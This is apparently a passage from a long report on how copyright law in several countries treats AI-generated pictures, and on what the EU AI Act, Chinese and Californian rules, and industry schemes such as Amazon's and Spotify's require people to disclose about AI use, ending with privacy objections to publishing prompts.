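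A low standard for originality helps a claimant only after she has shown that the expression is hers. In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo argue that an author has to conceive a work and carry it out, or control how others do so. In a Canadian case about *Suryast*, the public interest law clinic CIPPIC similarly argues that Sahni provided inputs to the software but contributed only ideas to the picture, not original expression.

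Maintaining the line also has a practical benefit for other artists. If typing "lighthouse at dusk" made someone the author of everything in the resulting picture, a person with a fast computer could claim thousands of lighthouse pictures in an afternoon. Other artists could still use the idea, but they would face many more possible infringement claims. The professors' concern about uncertainty is reasonable, because a designer can't easily predict how much drawing or editing would be enough. A clearer rule could reduce that uncertainty without treating every prompt as authorship.

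### A record of what the person determined

Huang, Yew and Venkatasubramanian (2025) discuss a work's generation history, the sequence of inputs and outputs that led to it, as evidence of control. The history can show whether a person's instructions changed the picture in the way she intended, which neither the finished picture nor a prompt count can show.

Suppose the designer writes "move the tower to the left and keep everything else". If the next picture does exactly that, the prompt and the two pictures together are good evidence that she determined the tower's position. If the next picture instead shows a different tower on a different coast, the prompt is evidence that she had little control. A log without the intermediate pictures would not show which of these happened.

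For version B, a useful record would therefore be organised around parts of the poster. The last column applies the Office's current approach, which a court might not follow:

| Part of the poster | Who determined it | Useful evidence | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the tower and cliffs | The designer, in her sketch | The sketch beside the finished poster | Hers where her drawing remains visible |
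| Empty sky | The designer asked for it, and the model rendered it | The prompt and the first output | The request is an idea, so she should exclude the rendering |
| Texture of the waves | The model | Neither the sketch nor the prompts specify it | Not hers |
| Repainted top of the tower | The designer, by hand | Versions before and after, or a layered file | Hers if the changes are creative enough |
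| Choice of one picture from many | The designer | The rejected pictures | Not authorship by itself |

A C2PA record can already hold some of this evidence, such as the sketch and the location of the repainted area. It would also need to keep the important intermediate pictures.

Of the forty prompts, the two that moved the tower and lowered the horizon would be worth keeping, along with the pictures from before and after each change. The other thirty-eight could be left out if they were failed attempts that left no trace in the poster.

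## How do other countries weigh prompts and records of the process?

Several other countries require a human contribution for copyright, but some accept that a person can make it through prompts. Most of the court rulings come from China, where courts protected AI-generated pictures in 2023 and 2024, then refused several claims in 2025, mainly because the claimants had not kept records of how they made the work.

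### *Li v. Liu*

In February 2023, a man surnamed Li used the open image model Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. He posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu as an "AI illustration". A blogger surnamed Liu used it to illustrate a poem, without Li's permission and without the platform's watermark. The Beijing Internet Court, in *Li v. Liu* (2023), ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

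Li's main evidence was a video in which he made the picture again:

1. He downloaded an image model and an add-on for Chinese-style portraits.
2. He entered a long prompt that covered the woman's hair, the light and the look of the film. He also entered a negative prompt, nearly all of which he had copied from an online forum.
3. He set the number of steps, the guidance scale and the seed, and generated a first picture.
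4. He changed the strength of the add-on and generated a second.
5. He lowered the seed by one and generated a third.
6. He added words such as "shy" and "cool pose", which produced the disputed picture.

The judges accepted that Stable Diffusion had drawn essentially all the lines and colours. They still considered Li the author because he had designed the figure through his prompts, set the layout through the parameters and kept adjusting the result until he was satisfied.

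The judges also rejected the comparison between a person prompting a model and a client commissioning a painting, which the US Copyright Office uses against Jason Allen. A hired artist brings their own will and judgment to the work, but a model has no will, so the judges saw only a person using a tool. This explains why the model can't be the author, but it doesn't show that Li determined the details, because possibly no one did.

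In court, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures. The judges took this as a sign that the result reflected personal choices, while the US Copyright Office treats variation as a sign that the user lacks control. Getting a different picture from a new prompt shows that the prompt affects the result, but getting one from the same prompt shows that something else affects it too. Lowering the seed by one also changes the picture, but it expresses no preference about how the picture should look.

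A second Chinese court reached a similar result in October 2024. The designer Lin Chen had made a night scene in which a half-heart balloon floats on a river and its reflection completes the heart. According to Huanqiu's *AI生成作品究竟有没有著作权*, he said he had revised his prompts dozens of times to adjust the balloon's size, light and shape, edited the picture in Photoshop and put it back through the AI tool. The Changshu People's Court protected the picture but not the idea of half a heart on water, and LexBlog explains that it did not find that a three-dimensional work with a similar concept infringed his copyright.

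### Chinese courts ask for original records

The next claimant, a designer surnamed Feng, had much less evidence of her process. She used Midjourney to make pictures of translucent, butterfly-shaped children's chairs, and published them with her prompts. After talks about working together failed, companies used her prompts to generate similar designs, revised them and sold the chairs. The Zhangjiagang People's Court rejected her claim in March 2025, and an appeal court in Suzhou upheld the decision.

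According to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the court wanted clear documentation of the creative process, with distinctive choices and changes such as refined prompts and adjusted settings. Feng had not kept the original records. Zhang and Li (2026) report in *AI-generated Content* that she tried to recreate the picture at the hearing, but the result differed significantly from the original.

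Feng's demonstration may have failed where Li's succeeded partly because Li used an open model with a known seed, while Feng used an online service. Her inability to reproduce the images is therefore weak evidence about how much she originally decided, but without records she had nothing better to offer.

In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court, which had accepted Li's video, rejected another claimant's attempts to re-create a picture. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* explains that the claimant had no generation records from the time, and that the court found the later simulations inconsistent with the original process and not comparable to it. The court required a claimant to explain three things and support them with evidence:

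- the creative thinking behind the picture
- the instructions entered
- how the claimant selected and modified the output.

Differences in the facts also help explain the stricter approach. Liu had offered no competing version of how Li's picture was made. In the 2025 case, the defendant, a technology company, said the two sides had chosen the material and written the prompts together. A re-creation can show that someone knows how to make a picture, but not who thought of the prompts. A log made at the time would help more if it showed which user account entered each prompt, although the two sides might still have agreed on the wording by phone.

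Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Technology's Legal Edge argues that Chinese courts have applied one principle throughout and that Feng lost because she claimed the first output of a single prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, see a stricter approach, in which missing records or a failure to reproduce the output can undermine a claim. The second reading fits the two Beijing decisions better. The designer of version B should therefore keep all forty prompts, with their settings and outputs, because keeping only the two that visibly moved the tower and the horizon would be risky in China.

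### Copyright in the prompt itself

Feng's competitors had copied her prompts, so she might have tried to claim copyright in the prompts instead of the pictures. A Shanghai court considered that kind of claim in November 2025, in a case that Barry Sookman discusses in *Copyright in AI prompts* (2026). A company had written several sets of prompts for an image generator, with specifications such as an Art Nouveau style, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*. The court treated these unstructured lists as ideas, not original expression. A prompt that does contain original expression, such as a poem, could still be protected.

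Scripts are easier to protect. A court in Guangzhou gave two people suspended prison sentences for recording and reselling AI-generated short dramas. According to Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying*, the court found the dramas original because their creators had supplied scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts. A script is stronger evidence of direction than a list of visual styles because it can fix the characters' words and the order of events.

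### What China has not settled

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued national guidance on AI disputes but left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court acknowledged significant disagreement and wanted to learn from more cases. The earlier rulings therefore serve as examples, but there is still no settled national rule.

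Scholars have criticised the comparison with a camera on which *Li v. Liu* relies. Jinping Zhang (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, points out that a photographer arranges visible things and the camera records them mechanically. An image model turns words into a picture and makes many choices along the way. Zhang would protect the result only if it meets three conditions:

- **A concrete conception.** The person has described the key elements of expression, not just a general idea.
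- **Controlled fixation.** The person has enough control for that conception to be an effective cause of the final expression.
- **A creation record.** The person has evidence of their original contribution.

The second condition addresses a weakness in *Li v. Liu* by requiring that the prompts caused what is original in the picture, not just that the user made choices. The third also defines what the author owns. Zhang worries that without such limits, people could spread AI-generated pictures online and demand money from anyone who used one. Wan and Li (2026) add in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* that even elaborate instructions don't necessarily establish originality or a stable link between the instructions and the result.

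### Japan

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs issued guidance in 2024 that treats prompts, attempts and selection separately:

- **Instructions.** Detailed instructions help if they specify creative expression. A long prompt that conveys only ideas does not.
- **Attempts.** A large number of attempts has no weight by itself. Repeated attempts can support a claim if the user looks at each result and corrects the instructions.
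- **Selection.** Merely choosing one of several outputs is not enough.

A person can also have copyright in creative changes they make to the output afterwards. Under this approach, version B's forty prompts would help the designer only if they were corrections, not retries.

In November 2025, police in Chiba, Japan, referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly using someone else's AI-generated picture on book covers without permission. OECD's *First Copyright Violation Case Involving AI-Generated Images in Japan* (2025) describes it as the country's first legal action of this kind. The picture's maker said he had given Stable Diffusion detailed instructions and entered more than 20,000 prompts, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), and the police concluded that the maker owned the copyright.

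The case is weaker support for prompting than it seems from the number of prompts. The referral was a police decision, not a court ruling, and under the agency's guidance the number of prompts would matter only with evidence of what they specified and how he revised them.

### South Korea

South Korea separates the human parts of a work from the generated parts. Its culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission, which handles registration, published guidelines in June 2025. According to AI Matters' *South Korea Issues First Copyright Guidelines for AI-Generated Content*, applicants can't register material that AI generated alone, but may be able to register a work if they used AI as a tool and contributed creatively. One way to contribute is to give the model their own copyrighted material, as the designer of version B did with her sketch.

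In Korea, registration covers only the parts with a creative human contribution, and trivial changes don't qualify. According to Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, the commission also doesn't treat output as a work if the prompts behind it lack human creative contribution, and no Korean court has yet ruled on the question.

The best-known example is the generative AI film *AI Suro Buin*, which South Korea's Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (2025) cites in its account of registration. The Korea Copyright Commission registered the film as a compilation, so protection covers the selection and arrangement of the material but not the individual generated images. This closely resembles the US registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*.

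### The European Union

EU copyright law protects a work that is its author's "own intellectual creation". In *Painer* (2011), a case about a portrait photograph, the EU's Court of Justice explained that a photographer can meet this test through free and creative choices, such as the pose, lighting and framing. National courts have to decide whether prompts can express such choices.

The Munich District Court (2026) did so in February, when a man sued over the use of three logos that he had made with generative AI. He compared himself to a sculptor who works on a stone step by step, checks it against the idea in his mind and corrects it where necessary. The court refused to protect any of the logos. The law firm CMS summarises its reasons:

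- **Laptop.** The prompt was two lines long and asked for a "simple, but unusual" logo for a website with legal texts. It contained no creative decisions that could have influenced the logo's appearance.
- **Envelope.** The prompt ran to 1,700 characters, but its descriptions were too abstract to determine the appearance. The time and effort involved did not help.
- **Handshake.** The man had refined this logo over several versions, but his requests were also too abstract and open-ended.

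AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) leaves room for copyright through prompting. Its official headnotes allow for human influence that builds up over successive prompts, provided that the output reflects the prompter's personality. The sculptor comparison would therefore have been stronger if the prompts had specified particular shapes. A sculptor removes a specific piece of stone, while someone who asks for a more unusual logo leaves the choice of changes to the model.

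Unlike Allen, the claimant had disclosed his prompts, so the judges could examine what he had asked for. Those prompts became the main evidence against him. The ruling came from a local court, so other German courts need not follow it.

An Italian court reportedly reached a similar result in November 2026 (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026, *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*). The creators of "Italian brainrot" characters tried to stop the sale of a set of trading cards, but a judge in Genoa found that their ChatGPT session, which consisted of six prompts over 15 minutes, did not prove authorship. A saved session is little help as evidence of authorship if it shows that the model made most of the decisions.

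### The United Kingdom

British law has an unusual rule for computer-generated works with no human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create the work as its author. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* quotes the rule, which is section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988.

This could give the designer of version A a copyright that she would probably not get elsewhere. She made the arrangements for the poster when she opened the generator and typed her sentence, although the company that runs the model could argue that it made the more important ones. The evidence would need to show who made the arrangements, not how many details she decided.

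However, the rule fits poorly with the requirement that a work be original. Mondaq's *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright* notes that UK courts now apply the same basic originality test as the EU, and it is hard to see how a work with no human author could be anyone's own intellectual creation. The older British test of skill, labour and judgment might have favoured the man who refined the handshake logo in the Munich case.

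The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, did not change the law. According to *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, the government is keeping section 9(3) under review but would prefer to remove it. Repeal would end protection for wholly computer-generated works, but people who use AI as an aid could still have copyright in their own creative contribution. Version A would then probably lose its protection, while the designer of version B could still rely on her sketch and retouching.

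### The systems compared

| | What counts as direction | Can prompts suffice? | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Specific prompts, settings, revisions and edits | Yes in *Li v. Liu*, but no national rule | Original prompts, settings and outputs, with an explanation of the choices |
| Japan | Instructions that specify expression, and corrections after seeing results | Possibly, if detailed enough | No fixed list, but prompts and successive outputs would be relevant |
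| South Korea | The person's own material, creative edits and arrangement | Not without a creative human contribution | Enough to identify the human part |
| EU (Munich ruling) | Creative decisions that recognisably shape the output | In principle, but not for the three logos | Prompts that a court can compare with the output |
| UK | Arrangements for a computer-generated work, or creative choices in an AI-assisted one | Possibly, while section 9(3) remains | Who made the arrangements, or what the person created |

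## What do labelling laws and industry rules ask people to declare?

Copyright depends on which parts of a work a person determined, but labelling laws mostly require people to declare whether AI generated or altered it, so the designer's forty prompts make almost no difference. Human involvement matters in a few cases, mainly when someone has checked a text before publishing it. Under some industry schemes, people declare more detail, such as which parts of a song came from AI or how heavily an author edited a generated picture.

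### Marks and labels under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Two of its duties concern the origin of media:

- **Marking.** A provider, meaning a company that offers an AI system under its own name, must ensure that software can recognise the system's images, video, audio and text as AI-generated or manipulated.
- **Labelling.** A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses AI for more than private purposes, must tell the public when an image, video or recording is a deepfake. Deployers must also label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it.

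Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Deployers got no extension. They don't have to label deepfakes from before August, but they do have to label an older text if they publish it after that date.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must mark content that mixes AI and human material as well as content that AI generated alone. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, however. The image generator's provider therefore has to mark version B's picture as well as version A's. It doesn't have to keep a history of the picture's origin and changes.

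According to the European Commission, the mark focuses on how the content came about, "not on who created the content". Providers should not process information about the creator to mark or detect AI content. This protects privacy, but it means the compulsory mark won't contain the designer's name or role.

The law requires the deployer, meaning whoever decides whether and how to use AI, to label a deepfake. If an advertising agency generates one, the deployer is the agency, not the animator it employs. A client who commissions the advertisement and leaves the use of AI to the agency is not a deployer either. The rule does not determine who gets credit for making the advertisement.

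### AI edits that need no mark

Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing, or of edits that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The main test is whether the edit affects the content's meaning, style or intent. The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and lightly polishing a text | Summarising a text, or rewriting it so that its style, structure and meaning change |
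| Translating a text | Generating realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
| Minor cropping and colour correction | Extreme colour or contrast changes that alter the message |
| Removing dust spots, or blurring faces | Removing or adding people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Filling in the edges of a picture to fit a new shape | Combining images so that they represent events differently |

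Unlike IPTC's codes, this test doesn't depend on the tool. If the designer uses AI to remove a seagull from her photograph, the picture probably still means the same thing and needs no mark. Removing a sinking ship from a news photograph would require a mark. Like the codes, the test doesn't depend on who suggested the removal.

A test based on meaning is hard to automate. The provider's software adds the mark when it makes the edit, and an eraser tool can't reliably distinguish an irrelevant seagull from a ship that is the subject of a news story. A cautious company might therefore mark every use of the tool, including edits that the law exempts.

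### Which pictures need a visible label

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic image of a lighthouse could therefore be a deepfake even if no such lighthouse exists. Content can be a deepfake whether or not the deployer intended to deceive anyone.

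Version B's prompt asked for flat colours. A picture that obviously looks like an illustration would probably need no visible label, since few viewers would mistake it for a photograph. The same would be true of Version A if its single sentence had asked for that style. The designer's work doesn't affect this result, so a photorealistic picture could need a label even after a month of careful direction.

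Whether version C needs a label depends on where the picture appears. The guidelines treat a new background in a product advertisement as a minor change if its purpose is clearly aesthetic and it doesn't mislead people about the product. By analogy, a decorative poster with a new sky may need no label. In a report about last night's storm, the same sky would change what readers believe about the weather, so the publisher would very likely have to label it. The edit and the file could be identical in both cases, so no one could tell from a production record alone whether the law requires a label.

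Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film can carry the notice in its opening credits, and a gallery can print it on a leaflet or entrance ticket. This lighter rule applies only if the work's nature is evident to the audience. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rules apply.

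The European Commission describes creative works as works that "involve creative choices". Its examples include AI-generated music that resembles the style of existing artists, with no condition on how much a person contributed, although the phrase "creative choices" suggests a test of human direction. The Commission also treats this rule as separate from copyright. A work that qualifies for the lighter treatment may not have copyright, and labelling a work doesn't affect whether it can.

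### Text that someone has checked

Human involvement matters most for text on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or public safety. A publisher can leave out the label if two conditions are met:

1. A person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it.
2. A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission expects reviewers with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. An editor must have the authority to change or reject the text. Spell-checking, automated review and approval without real engagement don't count. The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

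A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-generated summary without a label if its editor-in-chief has properly checked it. A website must label its AI-generated articles if another AI system reviews them and a person corrects only the grammar. Someone who self-publishes an AI-generated book on climate change must also label it if no competent person has reviewed it.

The exemption depends on whether a person checked the text, regardless of who wrote it. If a journalist supplies only a headline, a model writes the article, and an editor verifies every fact, the article doesn't need a label. It does need one if the journalist spends a week directing the model through the argument but publishes the result without a factual review. This makes sense for a law about deception, because readers of a storm warning, for example, mainly need to know whether it's accurate. But it means that a missing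 label isn't evidence that a person wrote the text.

Pictures have no equivalent exemption, so a deepfake needs a label even if an art director has examined it carefully and taken full responsibility for it.

### The Code of Practice

Six independent experts drafted a voluntary code to help companies comply, with input from more than 180 participants. The final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 June 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance. Companies that don't sign can comply by other means, but they have to explain how.

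Providers that sign the code agree to mark most images, video and audio with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text, currently under 200 tokens, is exempt from watermarking.

The required metadata has to state whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Everything else that could help describe human direction is optional:

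- Providers are free to name the AI model and its version, and the code encourages them to add the name of the system, the company and the time.
- For altered content, it encourages them to record the type of edit, such as the removal of an object.
- Their detection tools may show what proportion of the content came from AI, or where the AI changes are.

Bontcheva and colleagues advise providers to limit complexity by combining several AI operations into a single metadata marker, which would make the history less detailed. This is reasonable if a platform only wants to know whether AI altered the file, but it wouldn't help the designer if she had made a series of deliberate corrections and wanted to show their order.

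The code also doesn't commit providers to keeping prompts. Providers may log what their systems generate so that they can recognise it later, but the logs must be limited to output, and users must have control over what the provider stores. The drafters added that this measure is not a general commitment to "log, monitor, or retain prompts". If a user asks for personal information in the metadata, the code encourages the provider to keep it separate from the AI mark. The same file could therefore hold both the mark and the designer's signed statement about her role.

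The code's commitment on existing records is more useful to her. When a user gives a picture to an AI system, the provider must try to preserve any metadata marks it recognises. If version C's photograph came with a record from the camera, the sky generator's provider shouldn't deliberately discard it. Platforms cause many of the losses of such records, but the code only encourages them to preserve the marks.

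Deployers who sign agree to add a visible label with the capital letters "AI" as its main element. They can use a free EU icon or design their own.

### What happened to "AI-assisted"

The code nearly included a compulsory distinction between two degrees of AI use. In the first draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in December, signatories would have had to classify deepfakes and public-interest text as one of the following:

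- **Fully AI-generated**, for content that the system generated "fully and autonomously" without authentic human-authored content. The examples included images, video and audio based on prompts.
- **AI-assisted**, for content with mixed human and AI involvement, where AI affected features such as the meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone. The examples included face replacement, object removal, and AI rewriting of a person's text.

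The second draft, in March 2026, dropped these categories. The European Commission said that the drafters had "completely removed" them as part of a more flexible and practical approach. In the introduction to *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) gave two general reasons for their changes. They had made anything beyond the AI Act voluntary, and they were leaving definitions and exceptions to the guidelines. Both reasons fit the removal of the categories, because Article 50 requires a deployer to disclose only that AI generated or manipulated the content, not to what degree.

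The distinction then returned in a weaker form:

| Version | Categories | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, December 2025 | "Fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" | Compulsory for signatories |
| Second draft, March 2026 | None, but a label could add words such as "Made by AI" or "Manipulated with AI" | Optional |
| Final code, June 2026 | Icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified", and a plain "AI" icon | "AI" compulsory, the added word encouraged |

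The code is slightly stricter for audio that people hear without a screen. The spoken notice has to specify, "where appropriate", whether AI generated or manipulated the recording.

User tests help explain why the added words were kept. Bontcheva and colleagues report that in tests across several member states, icons were significantly clearer and more noticeable when they included a word such as "modified". Participants said the extra word made the nature of the content less ambiguous. This fits the experiments in which readers took an unexplained AI label to mean that no person was involved.

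The original categories treated a picture made from prompts as autonomous work by the system, whether the user wrote one prompt or forty, so removing them was not much of a loss for people like the designer of version B. "Assisted" was also an odd word for a face swap, since it suggests that a person was in charge and the AI merely helped. "Modified" describes only what happened to the material, not who led the work. The first draft's stated purpose was to show how much of the content was deceptive, so it was never meant to measure credit.

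*What Counts as AI-Generated?*, in the newsletter aicentral, argued that removing the categories left open the basic question of when content becomes AI-generated enough to need disclosure. The July guidelines answer part of this question with examples of standard editing, but they don't settle how to describe a work that passes back and forth between a person and a model. A task force under the code is supposed to develop both common ways to disclose the type of AI involvement and an interactive layer for the icon that could show what AI changed.

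### China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on AI content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the service's name or code and a reference number. The rules do not require it to record a person's contribution.

The Chinese rules do use three grades. A platform labels an upload as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other signs. These grades describe how strong the evidence of AI use is, not how much AI the work contains, so all three lighthouse posters could get the same grade if their metadata survived.

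California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Legislators moved its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. A provider must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. It must also offer users the option of a visible label. The act doesn't cover text or require anyone to disclose how closely a person directed the result.

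### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In spring 2024, Meta began labelling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI" when it detected standard AI signals in their metadata or when users declared that they had used AI. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs after small edits. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, for example, got the label on a photograph of a basketball game and suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had caused it.

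The metadata may have been accurate in many of these cases, because someone had used an AI tool on the picture. The mistake was to label the picture "made with AI", which most people would take to mean that the scene never happened.

In July 2024, Meta changed the label to "AI info", which people could select for an explanation. This removed the false implication but told viewers less. In September, Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on content that AI had generated.

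This solution wouldn't satisfy the EU's rule for deepfakes. The European Commission doesn't consider a disclosure clear if it's under layers of menus where people can easily miss it. If a news outlet used AI to change the sky in a storm photograph, it would need a label that readers could see immediately, even though AI only edited the picture.

### Music credits

Labels for music can be more specific because a recording has parts that people already credit separately. In September 2025, Spotify announced support for a disclosure standard from DDEX, a music-industry standards body. Credits that follow the standard can show whether AI contributed to the vocals, the instruments or post-production work such as mixing.

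A songwriter who sings her own melody over AI-generated drums can therefore avoid a label that makes the whole song seem AI-generated. But these categories still describe what the AI contributed. If she writes the words and melody and uses an AI vocal performance, the credit will show AI vocals whether she accepted the first one or rejected fifty. The Velvet Sundown's claim of "human creative direction" wouldn't fit any of the three categories.

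Artists and rights holders declare this information through their labels and distributors. Spotify presented the credits as a way to inform listeners, not as a reason to promote a song less, so honest artists have one less reason to withhold the information. Deezer's detection software separately checks whether a recording contains AI-generated audio, but it can't check who chose the performance.

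### Books

Amazon has required authors who publish through its Kindle service to declare AI-generated content since September 2023. It divides AI use into two categories:

- **AI-generated.** An AI tool created the actual text, images or translation, even if the author edited it substantially afterwards.
- **AI-assisted.** The author created the content and used AI to edit, refine or check it. This category also covers an author who used AI to brainstorm ideas but wrote the text herself.

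Authors don't have to declare AI-assisted content. A novelist can take her plot from a chatbot without declaring it if she writes every sentence herself, but she has to declare sentences the chatbot writes, even if she invented the plot. This distinction resembles the one between ideas and expression in copyright law.

How a rule classifies AI translation depends on the rule's purpose. Amazon counts a translation by an AI tool as AI-generated because its rule is about what produced the words on the page. The EU guidelines are concerned with whether the meaning has changed, so they list AI translation among the edits that need no mark.

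Authors who declare AI-generated content on Amazon's form answer separately for text, images and translations. For text, they state whether AI produced some or all of it, and whether they edited it extensively or hardly at all. These answers describe human direction more closely than anything in the three labelling laws. But when Amazon introduced the rule, it didn't show the answers to buyers, so authors who had edited extensively got no public credit for it.

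The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark identifies books whose text a person wrote, rather than works made with AI. It allows minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks. The mark is easy to understand, but it has no version for someone who closely directed a model, and it gives little information about where the ideas came from.

### The Academy Awards

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, decided in its rules for the 2026 ceremony that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination. Voters were to consider "the degree to which a human was at the heart of the creative authorship".

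This is the only rule here that directly addresses the degree of human authorship, and it came without a scale or a compulsory disclosure form, so voters might not know what AI had contributed. A few months before the rule came out, an editor of *The Brutalist* revealed in an interview that the production had used AI to refine the actors' Hungarian pronunciation. Adrien Brody went on to win the award for best actor. Voters who knew about the change could decide whether it mattered to his performance, but they knew because the editor had chosen to talk about it.

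### Who checks

As written, the EU's rules have the strongest enforcement. National authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

Even these authorities may struggle to check human involvement. Signatories of the code that aren't established media organisations need a human review policy and a named responsible person or body to use the exemption for reviewed text, but they don't have to document the review of each article. An authority could find that a publisher has a sensible policy and enough staff, but find no record of whether anyone read a particular article before it appeared. Requiring a log for every text would create a lot of paperwork and could expose confidential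 editorial work.

The industry schemes rely even more on the person making the declaration. A false "Human Authored" claim breaches the author's licence to use the mark, but someone has to discover the breach before the licence can be enforced. Detection software can sometimes find undeclared AI content, but it is much less useful for identifying exaggerated claims of human editing.

### The three posters under two schemes

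Suppose the designer puts each lighthouse picture on the cover of a Kindle book, and also decides to use an EU icon whether or not the law requires one. She might classify them like this:

| | EU icon | Amazon's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: one sentence | "AI generated" | AI-generated, with minimal or no editing |
| Version B: sketch, forty prompts, retouching | Unclear, so the plain "AI" icon is safest | AI-generated, perhaps with extensive editing |
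| Version C: photograph with AI sky | "AI modified" | Arguably AI-assisted, with no declaration |

Version B is the difficult one to label. The law firm Philip Lee interprets the "generated" icon as covering works with no human-created elements or human editorial control "apart from prompting", which would exclude her picture because she sketched and retouched it. But the firm says the "modified" icon is for existing human-made content that someone has partially changed with AI, and a model rendered nearly all of her picture. Whether "modified" fits depends on whether the sketch was the original work or just an instruction, the same question that led to two different C2PA records for this poster.

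Amazon's rule is clearer here because a tool created the image itself. She could mention extensive editing if her retouching was substantial, but the form has no place for the sketch or the prompts, which came before the image. The declaration would therefore omit most of what she did to direct the picture.

For version C, she took the photograph herself and used AI to change it, so she could reasonably call the cover AI-assisted. Amazon could object that the sky is new content rather than an improvement to her own. If Amazon treated the sky as a generated image, she would have to declare it, even though she contributed far more to the cover than the model did.

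## What are the objections to disclosing prompts, and can they be met?

The designer of version B could publish her forty prompts to show the work that labels and publishing forms leave out. But doing so could expose her methods, her client or people she mentioned in the prompts. She can meet most of these objections by keeping them private and publishing only what others need to check the prompts later. That does little to protect the copy on the AI company's servers, which a court can order the company to hand over.

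### Personal data

A prompt can contain more personal information than the picture it produces. Suppose a man wants an image for his father's memorial card and types his father's name, illness and village to explain the mood. The picture may show only an empty path, but anyone who opened the prompt embedded in the file could read about the illness.

C2PA warns in its July 2026 white paper that prompts, reference images and other inputs may contain personal or otherwise sensitive data. It advises developers who embed a prompt to get "appropriate consent from the prompt author" and to comply with privacy rules. A manifest can be valid even if the developer ignored this advice.

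A user can agree to publish his own prompt, but he can't consent for his sister if he mentions her in it. He also can't effectively withdraw his consent once other people have copied the file. Consent would mean more if the program showed him the exact text to be disclosed each time he exported a picture, instead of asking him once when he opened his account.

### Sources, clients and political purposes

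Disclosing a prompt can reveal confidential information. Suppose a reporter illustrates an article about falsified hospital records by asking for "a night nurse photographing a ledger in a small coastal clinic". The article refers to its source only as an employee, but the hospital would know whom to suspect if it read the prompt. A designer's prompt might name a client whose new hotel is still secret, or a banned march she is making a poster for.

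Human rights and privacy groups have raised related concerns about provenance records in general. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines how provenance systems could increase surveillance if they lack the right safeguards, with a focus on journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), a conference talk about newsrooms, describes the physical danger to journalists in the field if a record reveals their identity, location or equipment.

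In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, written for the research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out that C2PA products can automatically record precise locations and details about creators. Some users of the standard want creators' names always attached to their work, but not every creator wants that. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that its system could make people lose control over personal information and could help others suppress speech. C2PA allows redaction and asks developers to let creators opt in, but Kaye and Dixon warn that products could override these protections.

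These warnings mainly concern names, places and devices. A prompt can also reveal what a person knew and what she wanted an audience to think, so hiding the signer's name isn't always enough. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) describes methods, from pseudonyms to full anonymity, for people in places such as conflict zones. None of them would protect the nurse if the reporter's prompt stayed in the file.

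### Trade secrets and livelihoods

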